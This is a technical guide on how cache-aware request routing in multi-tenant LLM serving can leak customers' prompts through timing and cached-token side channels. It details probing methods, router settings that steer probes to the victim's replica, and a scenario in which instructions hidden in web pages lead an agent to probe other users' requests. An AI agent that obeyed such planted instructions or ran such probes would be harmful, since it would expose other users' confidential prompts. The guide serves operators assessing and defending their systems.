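# Cache-aware request routing and prompt leakage in multi-tenant LLM serving

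## What a prefix cache reveals, and what a router adds

A large language model service runs many copies of a model, called replicas, and each keeps some results of its recent work. In cache-aware request routing, the router tends to send each request to a replica that has already processed the opening text of the prompt, because that replica can skip part of the computation. This saves time and money for multi-tenant services, which serve many unrelated customers from the same machines, but it can also leak customers' prompts. If a stranger correctly guesses how another customer's prompt begins and submits the guess, the router tends to send it to the replica that processed the original, where a fast reply can confirm the guess.

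### How a prefix cache saves work

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It handles each request in two phases. Prefill processes the entire prompt and produces the first token of the answer, and decoding then produces the remaining tokens one by one. During prefill, every layer of the model computes a "key" and a "value" for each token in the prompt. These are lists of numbers that the model uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones. The serving software stores them in GPU memory, in what is called the KV cache, while the request runs.

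A prefix cache keeps the same data after the request has ended so that later requests can reuse it. Reuse works only for identical openings. In the models behind virtually all chat services, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that share their first thousand tokens therefore have the same keys and values for those tokens. A single changed word prevents reuse from that point onward. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If the cache holds "The quick brown fox jumps", a prompt that begins "The quick brown fox runs" can reuse the data for the first four words. "A quick brown fox jumps" can reuse nothing because its first word is different.

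Serving engines do this matching in chunks. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes how the open-source engine vLLM stores keys and values in blocks of 16 tokens. vLLM labels each block with a hash of its own tokens and the previous block's label. For a new request, the engine reuses cached blocks from the start of the prompt until one fails to match, then computes the rest. Commercial services also set a minimum length for caching. OpenAI's minimum is 1,024 tokens on its recent models, and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation lists minimums from 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model.

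A request whose opening is already in the cache is a hit, and one that has to be computed in full is a miss. A hit shortens the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer, because that delay includes all of prefill. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that, for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100 GPU, computing one prompt token takes about 0.045 milliseconds at full utilization, while loading its stored key and value takes about 0.35 microseconds, less than a hundredth as long. Over a shared opening of 5,000 tokens, the difference adds up to more than 0.2 seconds, which a client can measure with an ordinary clock. On commercial services, with requests of 200 to 2,000 tokens, Song and colleagues typically saw gaps of several hundred milliseconds.

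### What a fast reply gives away

Suppose Alice and Bob have separate accounts with a service that keeps one prefix cache for everyone. Alice pastes in a 5,000-token draft contract and asks for a summary. A minute later Bob, who has a copy of the draft and wants to know whether anyone is working on it, submits the same text followed by his own question. By the estimate above, the service needs about 225 milliseconds to process the draft if nobody has sent it recently, and about 2 milliseconds if somebody has. Bob has already timed a few unrelated documents of the same length, so he knows how long a miss takes. If his answer starts 0.2 seconds sooner than it would after a miss, he can conclude that another customer sent the draft within the last few minutes, even though he never had access to Alice's request and no permission check failed.

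Bob's request is a probe, which starts with guessed text and is meant to reveal whether someone else has used that text. He may not need to time the response, because OpenAI and Anthropic both report with each response how many input tokens came from the cache, and they bill those tokens at a discount. If two customers share a cache, Bob can learn what he wants from this count, without the noise that network delays add to timings.

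Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *KeyPooling* that a hit shows only that *some* customer sharing the cache sent the text. It does not identify the account, and the attacker can get a hit only until the entry expires. An attacker can still do damage by confirming that a confidential set of instructions is in use, or that a supposedly leaked prompt is genuine. Song and colleagues give the example of a law firm whose document tool reveals its involvement in a merger before the merger is public.

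Recovering text that the attacker does not already have is considerably harder. The attacker extends a known opening one token at a time and keeps whichever continuation hits the cache. On a server in their own laboratory, Song and colleagues recovered tokens this way with a success rate of 89%, using an average of 111 queries per recovered token. Gu and colleagues could not make it work against commercial services, where they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. They considered the laboratory attacks unlikely to be a practical threat because those ran without network delay and needed the cache cleared between measurements. In *KeyPooling*, Sun and colleagues later recovered eight consecutive positions of a test text on one production route. They had planted the text themselves, and it carried only 16 bits of information in total, far less than a stranger's prose would.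 For most operators, the realistic concern is that an attacker could confirm a guess, which can be as long as a whole document.

Bob also can't usefully repeat his probe right away. The probe writes the draft into the cache, and until that entry expires or the server discards it, he will hit his own entry whether or not Alice ever sent anything.

### Many replicas, one holder

The example of Alice and Bob assumed a single machine, but a service with heavy traffic runs many replicas, usually each with its own request queue and cache. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) models this arrangement. OpenAI tells customers that cached states are stored on individual machines, and that a request can reuse a prefix only if it reaches a machine holding it.

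Because each replica has its own cache, the choice of replica affects how much of a prompt must be processed again. The simplest routers are cache-blind, meaning they ignore what each replica has cached. A round-robin router, for example, sends requests to the replicas in rotation. With eight replicas, Alice's second question about her contract then has about a one-in-eight chance of reaching the holder, the replica whose cache contains the draft. Any other replica has to process all 5,000 tokens again and store a second copy in memory that could have held something else. Long conversations lead to the most repeated work, because every new turn resends everything said so far. Cache-aware routers avoid this by considering how much of the prompt each replica already has, usually along with how busy the replica is.

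Bob's probe has the same chance as Alice's follow-up of reaching a replica that has cached the draft. Under round robin it usually reaches one that hasn't, and he learns little from the slow reply because another replica may still have the draft cached. Gu and colleagues may have measured this effect. For most of the services where they found caching, one request from the "victim" account was enough to produce a measurable speed-up in a later request. For the text-embedding service that OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure both sold, they had to send the victim's request 25 times. They suggest that these services routed requests at random to servers with separate caches, so the text had to be on many servers before a probe was likely to find it, but they could not inspect the services to check.

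A cache-aware router removes this obstacle. A probe works only where the victim's text is cached, and with the router that Sun and Xiao tested in *Where the Savings Go*, "the probe goes where the victim's prefix is". The router cannot distinguish Bob's request from Alice's follow-up, because both begin with the same 5,000 tokens and both would run faster on the same replica. An operator who wants the savings therefore has to find out how much the router helps strangers along with legitimate users, and what would be lost by withholding that help.

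In older attacks on hardware shared between cloud customers, getting onto the victim's machine (co-location) was a substantial problem with its own body of research. Song and colleagues were early to observe, in the closing discussion of *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, that co-location can be easier in language model services because schedulers there favor requests that match cached prefixes. They name SGLang, Parrot, Mooncake and BatchLLM as systems with such schedulers. The observation is one paragraph long and isn't backed by measurements. It also conflates two mechanisms that an operator has to examine separately, which are the choice of replica for a request and the order in which that replica serves its queue.

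### Where the risk stands in late 2026

The scenario with Alice and Bob was possible on several well-known services in 2024. In September and October of that year, Gu and colleagues audited 17 commercial providers. They sent a random prompt of 5,000 tokens from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95% from another account. They compared 250 response times measured this way with 250 for prompts that nobody had sent before. They found caching at eight providers. At seven of these, including OpenAI and Azure, at least one model shared its cache between unrelated customers. At OpenAI this was the embedding model, while the chat model they tested shared its cache only within an organization.

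A provider missing from the list may still have used caching. The researchers could tell from DeepSeek's responses that they were hitting its cache, but they found no significant difference in the timings. DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

The researchers informed the providers before publishing in early 2025, and at least five made changes. The large providers now share caches only within an account of some kind. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic shares them across organizations. Anthropic's own API also separates the workspaces within an organization, but its caches on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud are separated only by organization. This closes the simple version of the leak between two companies that each buy access directly from one of these providers.

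It does not help clusters that people run themselves. vLLM can stop groups of requests from sharing cached blocks by mixing an extra value, a cache salt, into the blocks' labels, but the salt is optional. Without one, any request can reuse any other's blocks. *CacheSolidarity* (2026), which proposes a defense for shared clusters like these, treats ordinary automatic prefix caching between users as insecure. A company that serves several departments or customers from one such cluster is roughly as exposed as the commercial providers were in 2024.

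The other gap is inside the account. An account boundary protects its members from outsiders and assumes that they trust one another, which is often untrue:

- **Applications.** A developer's product usually sends all its users' requests under one account. Song and colleagues built a document summarizer on DeepSeek's commercial service and played both victim and attacker as ordinary users of it. From response times alone, the attacker could tell which of 200 documents the victim had uploaded with 89% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 5%.
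- **Resellers.** Relays and gateways forward many customers' requests to a provider, frequently with shared credentials. Sun and colleagues examined five open-source gateways for *KeyPooling* and found that none assigned customers their own provider credentials by default. With a shared credential, all five let one customer read cache entries that another had created, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, the researchers saw reuse across accounts for 12 of the 28 model labels they tested.
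- **Agents.** An AI agent sends requests that no person reviews, and it may be reading untrusted web pages or email while it does so. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao argue that instructions hidden in such material could make the agent probe other requests under the same key. A stolen key gives its thief the same position.

The account holder can fix some of this. OpenAI lets account holders attach a separate cache key for each of their own users, and according to its documentation, the keys help prevent "cache-hit probing" between users. But the account holder has to know the problem exists and set the keys consistently.

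### Putting a number on the leak

Clusters leak to different degrees, because queues and network delays blur the difference between a cache hit and a miss. Sun and Xiao measure the leak by its single-probe advantage, ε, which is defined by a game. A fair coin toss decides whether the victim sends the guessed text or some other text of equal length. The attacker then sends one probe, sees its time to first token, and must say whether the victim sent the guessed text. The attacker is right with probability at most (1 + ε)/2. An advantage of 0 means the attacker does no better than chance, 0.3 means the attacker is right at most 65% of the time, and 1 means certainty.

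The same advantage also equals the share of real hits that the attacker calls hits minus the share of misses that the attacker calls hits, which is often a more convenient form. An attacker who calls "hit" on 60% of real hits and 30% of misses has an advantage of 0.3.

The harm from an advantage of 0.3 depends on what the attacker already knew. If the attacker in the last example tries a hundred candidate texts, only one of which is in the cache, about thirty of the misses will look like hits, so any apparent hit has only about a 2% chance of being real. The same advantage is much more useful to an attacker who has a shortlist of two or three plausible documents.

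Any measured advantage also has to be compared with a noise bound, because a finite set of noisy timings will show some difference between hits and misses even when there is no real one. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao choose the best cutoff time on half of their probes, measure the advantage on the other half, and report an upper bound that should hold with 95% confidence. They then simulate the same procedure with no leak and use the 95th percentile of the results as the noise bound. With 1,000 probes each for hits and misses, the noise bound is 0.088, and with 7,400 it falls to 0.029. A reading of 0.05 is therefore evidence of a leak in the larger test but not in the smaller one. A reading below the noise bound means that the test found nothing at that sample size, but it could have missed a leak smaller than the bound.

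In one test, they sent probes from the victim's own account for a 7,168-token prefix, on a cluster of two replicas with cache-aware routing and a separate cache for each account. The upper bound on the advantage was 0.263, or at most about 63% right guesses, compared with noise bounds of 0.082 to 0.116 for that group of tests. With no protection, the bound was 0.285, a difference too small for the test to resolve.

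## Find out how the router picks a replica

The router's selection rule determines whether a probe reaches the holder. Most cache-aware routers look up the prompt in an index of cached prefixes, check how busy each replica is, and weigh the match against the load. They differ in where the index entries come from and in how long a queue must get before it outweighs a match. Some routers take cached text into account by default, while others do so only after an operator turns the feature on.

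### One routing decision, step by step

Suppose an 8,000-token request arrives at a cluster with two replicas, A and B. The router splits the prompt into blocks, much as the engine does, and checks each replica for them in order, stopping at the first block the replica lacks. llm-d's *KV-Cache Indexer*, part of the documentation for an open-source system that serves models on Kubernetes clusters, gives an example with a prompt of five blocks. A replica that has the first four blocks scores 4. A replica without the first block scores 0 even if it has the last two, because the engine can't reuse them on their own. For the 8,000-token request, the lookup shows that A has cached the first 7,000 tokens and B has cached none.

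The router then checks the load. A still has 6,000 tokens of other requests to process, and B has 1,000. A simple rule turns these figures into a cost for each replica, and the request goes to the replica with the lowest cost:

cost = pending work + prompt length − weight × matched tokens

| | Replica A | Replica B |
|---|---|---|
| Pending work | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Matched tokens | 7,000 | 0 |
| Cost with weight 1 | 6,000 + 8,000 − 7,000 = 7,000 | 1,000 + 8,000 − 0 = 9,000 |
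| Cost with weight 0.5 | 6,000 + 8,000 − 3,500 = 10,500 | 1,000 + 8,000 − 0 = 9,000 |

With a weight of 1, the router picks A, although A's queue is six times as long as B's. It is then comparing how many tokens each replica must process before it can start its answer, so it picks the one that will probably answer first. With a weight of 0.5, a cached token counts for only half a queued token, and the router picks B.

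The prompt length is the same for both replicas, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The router picks A if the weight times A's 7,000 matched tokens exceeds its 5,000 tokens of extra pending work, which is true for any weight above about 0.71. The same comparison works for any replica with a match and any rival without one, and it shows why long guesses are more dangerous than short ones. With a weight of 1, a 7,000-token match can outweigh almost 7,000 tokens of extra pending work, but a 500-token match can outweigh only less than 500. The rule doesn't depend on who sent the request, so the router would also send another customer's probe to A.

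Production routers use similar rules. Dynamo, NVIDIA's open-source framework for inference clusters, adds a term for decoding. According to NVIDIA's *Router Design*, its router takes the prompt work already assigned to a replica, adds the new prompt, subtracts a credit for cached blocks, and adds the blocks that the replica must keep in memory while it generates answers. NVIDIA's example compares three replicas that have cached 2, 5 and 8 blocks of a 10-block prompt and would have decoding loads of 10, 5 and 9 blocks. Their totals are 18, 10 and 11. The second replica gets the request because its total is lowest, even though the third has cached more of the prompt.

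AMD's Infera, another framework of this kind, ranks replicas in the same order as the simple rule but uses a different formula. In AMD's *KV-aware routing*, the cost is the weight times the number of uncached blocks, plus the number of blocks already active on the replica. The weight also multiplies the prompt length, but this adds the same amount to every replica's cost, so it doesn't affect the ranking. AMD's default weight is 1, but for clusters that run prefill and decoding on separate machines, AMD gives 20 as a typical weight on the prefill side. With that weight, the router in the example above would keep choosing A until A's queue was 140,000 tokens longer than B's.

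### Where the index gets its entries

An approximate index is the router's own record of which prompts it sent to which replicas. llm-d's *Prefix-Cache Aware Routing* describes one that needs no information from the replicas. The router cuts each prompt into blocks of fixed size, estimating token counts from the number of characters, and computes a chain of hashes. After choosing a replica, it records those blocks under that replica, and it drops the least recently used entries when the index fills up. The record can be wrong because a replica short of memory may discard a prefix that the router still lists. Ray Serve, a model-serving library, has another source of error. According to Anyscale's *LLM KV Token Aware Routing*, Ray's router tracks strings of text, while engines cache tokens.

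The router maintains an exact index from events that each replica's engine publishes when it stores or removes a block. In llm-d's precise mode, the router also sends each prompt to a vLLM endpoint for tokenizing, so that it compares the same tokens as the engine. Dynamo's replicas number their events. If the router receives event 12 straight after event 10, it requests the missing event from the replica. When a new replica appears, the router reads that replica's entire index.

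Even an exact index lags slightly, because an engine can report a block only after computing it. NVIDIA's *Configuration and Tuning* gives the example of many requests with the same system prompt arriving in one batch. No replica has reported the prompt yet, so the router finds no match and spreads the requests across the cluster, and every replica computes and caches the same text. To avoid this, both Dynamo and llm-d can add short-lived predicted entries as soon as they route a request. With that option on, an exact router behaves like an approximate one for the first few seconds.

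A router can also mix the two methods. SMG's *KV Events Cache-Aware Routing* describes how SGLang's gateway, called SMG on the command line, uses events for the replicas it receives them from and falls back to an approximate record for the rest. The gateway can therefore use a different method for one misconfigured replica than for the others without any visible failure.

An exact index is usually more useful to an attacker than an approximate one. An approximate router may send a probe to a replica that has already discarded the victim's text, and the attacker may wrongly conclude from the slow reply that nobody sent that text. Once an exact router receives the removal event, it no longer lists that replica as having the text and can send the probe to another replica that still has a copy. Operators want the same accuracy because it can reduce latency. *KV-Cache Wins You Can See* (Ayoub,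 Harnik and colleagues) reports a 90th-percentile time to first token of 0.54 seconds with llm-d's precise mode and 31 seconds with its approximate mode, on a heavily loaded cluster of eight replicas.

### Rules and defaults in current routers

**SGLang** is an open-source inference engine with its own router, the SGLang Model Gateway. The gateway uses cache-aware routing by default, and the alternatives include random choice, rotation, and picking the less loaded of two randomly sampled replicas. In the April 2026 documentation, SGLang sets the minimum match for a cache hit at 30% of the prompt. This threshold does little to stop a probe, because if an attacker correctly guesses a long document and adds a short question, well over 90% of the prompt will match.

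According to SMG's *Cache-Aware Routing*, load overrides a cache match only when two conditions hold. The busiest replica's load must exceed the least busy replica's by more than a set amount (64 by default), and it must also be more than a set multiple of it (1.5 by default). If the loads are 100 and 30, both conditions hold and the request goes to the least loaded replica. If they are 300 and 220, the difference is large enough but the ratio is not, so the router still follows the match. With these defaults, load never overrides a match on a cluster where no replica's load goes above 64.

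These thresholds have changed over time, and the documentation is inconsistent. The example in a November 2025 version of the SGLang documentation used a minimum match of 0.5, an absolute difference of 32 and a ratio of 1.0001. With a ratio so close to 1, the absolute difference was in practice the only condition, and the router switched to balancing by load much sooner. For the minimum match, SMG's *Load Balancing* gives a default of 0.3, while the page on KV events gives 0.5. The launch command of the running gateway is a better guide than the documentation.

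**vLLM** has more than one cache-aware design, so clusters that run it may follow different routing rules. LMCache (2026), which makes a storage layer for KV caches, says that Dynamo's KV-aware router was first demonstrated in vLLM's production stack, a reference setup for running vLLM on Kubernetes. The documentation for vLLM's `vllm-router` program describes a policy much like SGLang's, with an approximate record of prefixes for each replica. The sample command sets a minimum match of 50%, an absolute load difference of 32 and a ratio of 1.1. An operator of the production stack should check which routing logic the deployment uses before relying on either description.

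**llm-d**'s standard setup uses the approximate index, and the precise one is an option for larger deployments. A related Kubernetes project supplies a similar component, which is part of the default configuration, according to Gateway API Inference Extension's *Prefix Aware*. An operator who installs the standard setup may therefore have cache-aware routing without having chosen it. In both modes, llm-d scores each replica on its share of matched blocks and combines that score with others for queue length and memory use. The point at which load outweighs matched blocks depends on how the deployment's configuration balances these scores. The precise mode counts a block in GPU memory as 1 and a block moved to ordinary memory as 0.8.

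**Dynamo.** NVIDIA's *Routing Concepts* explains that operators must turn on cache-aware routing in Dynamo with `--router-mode kv`. The router then gives a credit of 1 for each cached block in GPU memory, 0.75 for each block in ordinary memory and 0.25 for each block on disk. It always picks the replica with the lowest cost unless the operator sets a "temperature" above 0, which adds some randomness. Overloaded replicas can be excluded before scoring, but otherwise load affects the choice gradually, with no cutoff.

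Dynamo's router has an optional decay setting, 0 by default, that reduces the credit a busy replica gets for holding a cached prefix. The router divides the credit by 1 + decay × excess, where the excess is the replica's extra prefill work compared with the least loaded replica, divided by the size of the new request. Take replicas A and B again, with a weight of 1, a decay of 1 and no decoding load. A's excess is 5,000 / 8,000 = 0.625, so its credit falls from 7,000 to about 4,300 and its cost rises to about 9,700. The router now picks B, which has a lower cost of 9,000.

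Cached text can also affect *when* a Dynamo router forwards a request. The router can hold requests in its own queue while all replicas are busy, and one of the two ordering policies favors requests with fewer uncached tokens. The queue is off by default, and its default order is first come, first served.

**Ray Serve.** Ray's *Prefix-aware routing* describes an optional router that was still in alpha in August 2026. It first compares queue lengths across replicas. If the difference is below a threshold and at least 10% of the prompt matches, the router picks the replica with the best match. If less than 10% matches, it picks the replica with the least cached text. If the difference in queue lengths is too large, it samples two replicas and picks the less busy one. The threshold is infinite by default, so load never overrides a match. The sample configuration sets it to 5, so load can override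 a match for operators who copy the sample.

The defaults for these systems compare as follows. For vLLM's router, the figures come from the sample command.

| Router | Documentation date | Index | How a match counts | When load overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang gateway | Apr 2026 | Approximate, or exact with events | Decides from 30% of the prompt | Difference above 64 and ratio above 1.5 |
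| vLLM router | Undated | Approximate | Decides from 50% of the prompt | Difference above 32 and ratio above 1.1 |
| llm-d, approximate | Sep 2026 | Approximate | One score among several | No fixed point |
| llm-d, precise | Sep 2026 | Exact | One score among several | No fixed point |
| NVIDIA Dynamo | Nov 2026 (rule), v1.4 (settings) | Exact, or approximate without events | Full credit per block in GPU memory | Gradually, through the cost |
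| AMD Infera | Nov 2026 | Exact | Weight of 1 per block | Gradually, through the cost |
| Ray Serve | Aug 2026 | Approximate | Decides from 10% of the prompt | Never |

Customers of a commercial service can't inspect its router in this way, so they have to rely on what the provider documents. OpenAI keeps cached states on individual machines, which makes a cached-token count of zero ambiguous. The prefix may have expired, or it may be on a machine that the request didn't reach. Account holders can also use OpenAI's prompt cache keys to keep their own users apart, but how well this works depends on how the application sets the key. Users can't choose the key if the application's server derives it from the logged-in user, but if the application accepts a key from the user's browser, anyone who learns another person's key can send it.

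The remaining questions are ones that a reviewer should answer for the particular cluster, because the defaults above don't settle them.

### Whose entries does the index consult?

Usually the index covers everyone who uses the same model. None of the five settings SGLang documents for its cache-aware policy, or the six for Ray's router, separates one customer's entries from another's. llm-d's precise index separates some requests, but for correctness, not privacy. It labels the same text differently if the requests use different LoRA adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behavior) or contain different images.

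Images need a separate check. When a request contains an image, AMD's router ignores the text match and looks for a replica that has recently served the same image, identified by a hash of its web address or data. Guessing an image can therefore affect which replica receives a request, as guessing a document can.

Dynamo comes closest to an explicit boundary. NVIDIA's *Standalone Indexer* describes an index that runs as its own service and keeps a separate tree for each combination of model and `tenant_id`. The tenant field is optional, though, and everyone who omits it shares one tenant called "default". Newer documentation uses a "routing group" instead. For routing between data centers, NVIDIA's *Multi-DC KV Routing and the DC Relay* defines an "indexer domain", a set of caches that the router may compare with one another. With any of these, the reviewer should check in real requests that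 the field is present and differs between customers who don't trust each other.

Narrowing the index need not reduce cache reuse much. In the benchmark by Ayoub and colleagues, each of 150 business customers had its own 6,000-token context, shared by five employees. All the savings from those contexts came from reuse within a customer, so an index limited to each customer's own entries would have found the same matches.

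### Does the salt reach the router's index?

A cache salt can protect the engine's cache without changing how the router behaves. vLLM's *Prefix Caching* explains that the engine mixes the salt into the hash of a prompt's first block, and each later block's hash depends on the one before it, so the salt affects them all. If the router's index ignores the salt, however, the router still matches Bob's probe to Alice's contract and sends it to the replica that holds the contract. The probe misses the cache there, so Bob saves no computation, but the router has still chosen his queue based on Alice's text.

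Dynamo shows how this can happen. Its router computes its own hashes from the tokens for matching, because the engines' hashes may include salts that the router can't reproduce. In NVIDIA's *dynamo-llm 1.3.0-dev.1*, a development version from June 2026, the lookup uses the tokens, any images, the name of the LoRA adapter and a flag for a technique that speeds up decoding, but not the salt.

NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.4.0* then announced routing that takes the salt into account and isolates tenants. The hashing library for that version supports this, since it uses the salt as the starting value for every block's hash. But the settings guide for about the same version mentions the salt only for an experimental mode that tracks active requests. It notes that the main index lookups still use "public" block hashes, but doesn't explain whether those hashes include the salt. A cluster that still runs v1.3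 should count as unprotected in this respect, and later versions need testing. NVIDIA's *Releases Data* lists v1.6.0, from October 22, 2026, as the current stable release.

At its most detailed log level, the June code records the hashes that the router looks up. A reviewer can send the same prompt twice with different salts and compare the logged hashes. If they are identical, the salt is not part of the lookup. If a version has no such log, the reviewer can send the same two requests and check whether the second goes to the same replica as the first more often than an unrelated prompt of the same length does.

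For the other systems, testing is the only safe way to find out. llm-d's description of its index covers adapters and images in detail but does not mention salts, and the cache-aware settings for SGLang and Ray do not include one.

### Does the router record a prefix at dispatch or after computation?

An approximate router records the prefix when it dispatches a request, so a probe can be routed to the same replica as a victim's prompt before that replica has computed anything. With an exact index, this can't happen until the engine has reported the victim's blocks, unless the router uses predicted entries in the meantime. llm-d recommends predicted entries for production and by default keeps each one for 2 seconds or until the engine confirms it. Dynamo leaves them off by default, and NVIDIA suggests keeping them for 5 seconds in workloads that send many similar requests at once.

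Because the router records requests at dispatch, a probe also leaves its own trace immediately. If the router sends Bob's probe to a replica that doesn't have the contract, it then lists that replica as a holder too, and a second probe may go there instead of to Alice's replica. Sun and Xiao ran into a version of this problem when they considered sending several probes at nearly the same moment. They report that the router on their test cluster sent the later probes to the replica where the first one had cached the prefix.

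The reviewer should also ask how long entries last. Dynamo's approximate mode drops them after 120 seconds by default. SGLang's gateway checks its record every 120 seconds, but it trims the record by size, not by age. Ray's router keeps old entries unless the operator enables eviction, so it may continue sending requests to a replica long after the engine there has discarded the text.

### When does load override a match?

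The effect of the thresholds in the table depends on the cluster's actual load, so a reviewer also needs the difference in load between the busiest and least busy replicas over a normal week, including nights and weekends. A setting that often diverts requests at noon may never do so at 3 a.m., and an attacker can choose when to send a probe.

In a cluster with several routers, each Dynamo router by default tracks only the active requests it sent itself. Operators can have the routers exchange updates, but NVIDIA describes these as best-effort and doesn't guarantee that two routers would make the same decision. One router may therefore treat a replica as overloaded while another keeps sending it matching requests.

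The reviewer should also find out whether anyone can change the routing rule for a single request. Dynamo accepts a per-request value for the cache credit through its direct router interface and some integrations. A client that could reach that interface could raise the credit so that the router sends its probes to a replica with a cache match even when that replica has a much longer queue.

A router's logs are more useful than timings for confirming what it does. With debug logging on, SGLang's gateway prints the size of the match and the chosen replica for each request. Infera's server has an administrative page that shows the router's estimate of how many blocks a given replica has cached. If an operator sends the same long prompt twice, the second request should leave that number unchanged.

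### Can a client choose or identify the replica?

Many routers can use a session key to keep a conversation on one replica without looking at the text. In Dynamo, the client sends an `X-Dynamo-Session-ID` header. The router places the first request in a session by its normal rule, then sends later requests with the same ID to the same replica until the session has been idle for a set time. This feature is off by default, and the header alone does not activate it. SGLang's gateway has policies for session affinity and for stateful chats, and Ray offers a separate experimental router that assigns sessions by hashing.

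Session keys can make a cluster safer, because other people's text no longer determines where a session's later requests go. They become a risk if clients can choose them freely. Someone who knows another user's session ID could get their own requests sent to that user's replica, and someone who opens many sessions could end up with one on every replica and send the same guess to each. The server in front of the router should discard any session headers that clients send and create its own from the authenticated user. It should also discard client-supplied fields that name a replica directly, which Dynamo supports for internal use.

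An attacker who knows which replica answered can also remove some of the noise by comparing a probe only with other requests to that replica. The routing guides for Dynamo, llm-d and Ray Serve do not mention whether responses identify the replica, and proxies in front of a router may add their own headers. You can check in a few minutes by sending some requests from outside and reading every header and usage field in the responses. A cached-token count above zero shows that the request reached a replica that had part of the prompt cached, though it doesn't identify which one.

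Administrative endpoints can reveal more than the responses do. SGLang's gateway requires no authentication by default, a setting SGLang advises using only in trusted environments. One of its endpoints lists every replica with its load, and another clears all caches. A client who could read the loads might work out which replica received a request by watching whose load went up. Access to the cache-clearing endpoint would be worse, because an attacker could remove the traces of earlier probes and start again. Dynamo also publishes metrics for each replica at `/metrics`, on the same port as ordinary requests. Operators should block these endpoints at the network edge and check from an ordinary customer's account that they can't be reached.

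## Estimate how often a stranger's request lands on the victim's replica

A probe can find another customer's text only if it reaches a replica that still holds that text. An operator can calculate how likely that is from the routing rule and the cluster's traffic, or measure it directly. The same probability determines how much honest users gain from the cache, so the operator needs it to estimate both the risk and how much of that gain would be lost by reducing the risk.

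### What co-location cost in public clouds

In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) tested how often an attacker could share a physical server with a chosen victim on Amazon's EC2, which rents out virtual machines. They launched 1,785 virtual machines over 18 days and landed on the same servers as 141 of 1,686 targets, or 8.4%. EC2 often put machines launched at about the same time on the same server, so they also tried launching 20 machines within minutes of a victim's start. They reached the victim's server in 12 of 30 attempts, and each attempt cost a few dollars.

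More recent clouds are cheaper to attack. In a serverless cloud, customers upload small functions and the provider decides where each one runs. Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Bit of a Close Talker*, deployed 64 attack functions on Microsoft's Azure Functions. The functions ran on 230 machines on average and shared at least one with the victim in all five runs. All their Azure experiments cost less than $25 in total.

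They also simulated a scheduler that saves startup time by sending functions that need the same software packages to the same machine. An attacker who requested the same packages as the victim almost always shared a machine with the victim, while attackers who ignored the packages never did, however many functions they deployed.

Cache-aware routing resembles that scheduler, but it uses the prompt's opening text instead of a package list. The attacker has to write out a guess at that text anyway, and the router uses the guess to send the request to the right replica. The same request also reveals the cache hit, whereas an attacker on EC2 who reached the victim's server still had to find a way to extract information from it.

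### Savings and leakage shrink together

In *Where the Savings Go*, from November 2026, Sun and Xiao describe co-location with a single probability, π. Suppose the victim has sent some text, and a later request begins with the same text. π is the probability that the later request finds that text in the cache of the replica it reaches. If the text is h tokens long, the request can expect to skip this much computation:

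expected saving = π × h tokens

Sun and Xiao prove that their lower bound on the advantage of a single probe has the same factor:

advantage ≥ π × (the bound for a probe that always finds the text)

If the router ignores content and spreads requests evenly over N replicas, one of which holds the victim's text, the share π of probes that reach that replica is 1/N. Only those probes give the attacker any information. The proof relies on the fact that the cache on any other replica is the same whether or not the victim sent the text, so the attacker learns nothing from its reply.

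Suppose an attacker probing a single replica calls "hit" on 90% of real hits and 5% of misses, a difference, or advantage, of 0.85. With four replicas and even, cache-blind routing, a quarter of the probes reach the replica that has the victim's text cached. When the victim has sent the text, the attacker now calls "hit" in 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 26%, of cases. Subtracting the 5% of false alarms leaves an advantage of about 0.21, a quarter of 0.85.

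This effect, which Sun and Xiao call dilution, makes the attacker succeed less often, but it doesn't necessarily make a positive result less trustworthy. If responses report how many tokens came from the cache, false alarms almost disappear. With four replicas, an attacker then misses three quarters of the cases in which the victim sent the text, but can still rely on any hit. An operator who protects highly sensitive documents may find a 25% chance of near-certain confirmation unacceptable.

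Even routing across replicas reduces honest users' cache savings as much as the attacker's, because the router treats Alice's follow-up question and Bob's probe alike. With four replicas, each skips an average of 1,250 of the draft's 5,000 tokens. By Song and colleagues' timing estimate, this saves about 56 milliseconds on average, compared with 223 for skipping all 5,000. Going from four replicas to eight halves both the saving and the attacker's advantage.

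In many services, most cache reuse happens within one customer's account, for example when a conversation continues, and reveals nothing to other customers. Cache-blind routing reduces this reuse too. A defense that distinguishes customers can reduce what strangers learn while keeping the savings from reuse within each account.

Operators need to correct published attack results for π before applying them to a cluster. For example, Song and colleagues assume that the attacker and the victim use the same caches, so π is 1. That is nearly right for a router that nearly always sends a request to the replica with the matching cache, but far too pessimistic for round robin over 20 replicas.

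### Repeated attempts

An attacker can make up for a low π by trying again. If each of i requests goes to a replica chosen independently and evenly from N, the probability that at least one reaches the holder is:

1 − (1 − 1/N)^i

With four replicas, one request lands on the victim's replica with probability 0.25. Four requests all miss it with probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, so at least one lands there with probability of about 0.68. Honest users who send the same text repeatedly recover their cache savings by the same factor.

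| Replicas | 1 try | 2 tries | 4 tries | 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 | above 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

For a 90% chance of reaching the victim's replica, an attacker needs about 2.3 times as many tries as there are replicas, or 18 tries with eight replicas. Shao and colleagues found that random placement has the same weakness, since attackers in their simulations could overcome it by deploying enough functions.

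But the attacker doesn't recover the full advantage, because each try can produce a false alarm. At a 5% false-alarm rate per try, eight tries produce at least one false alarm 34% of the time. Each probe also leaves a copy of the guess on the replica it reaches, so probing that replica again reveals nothing.

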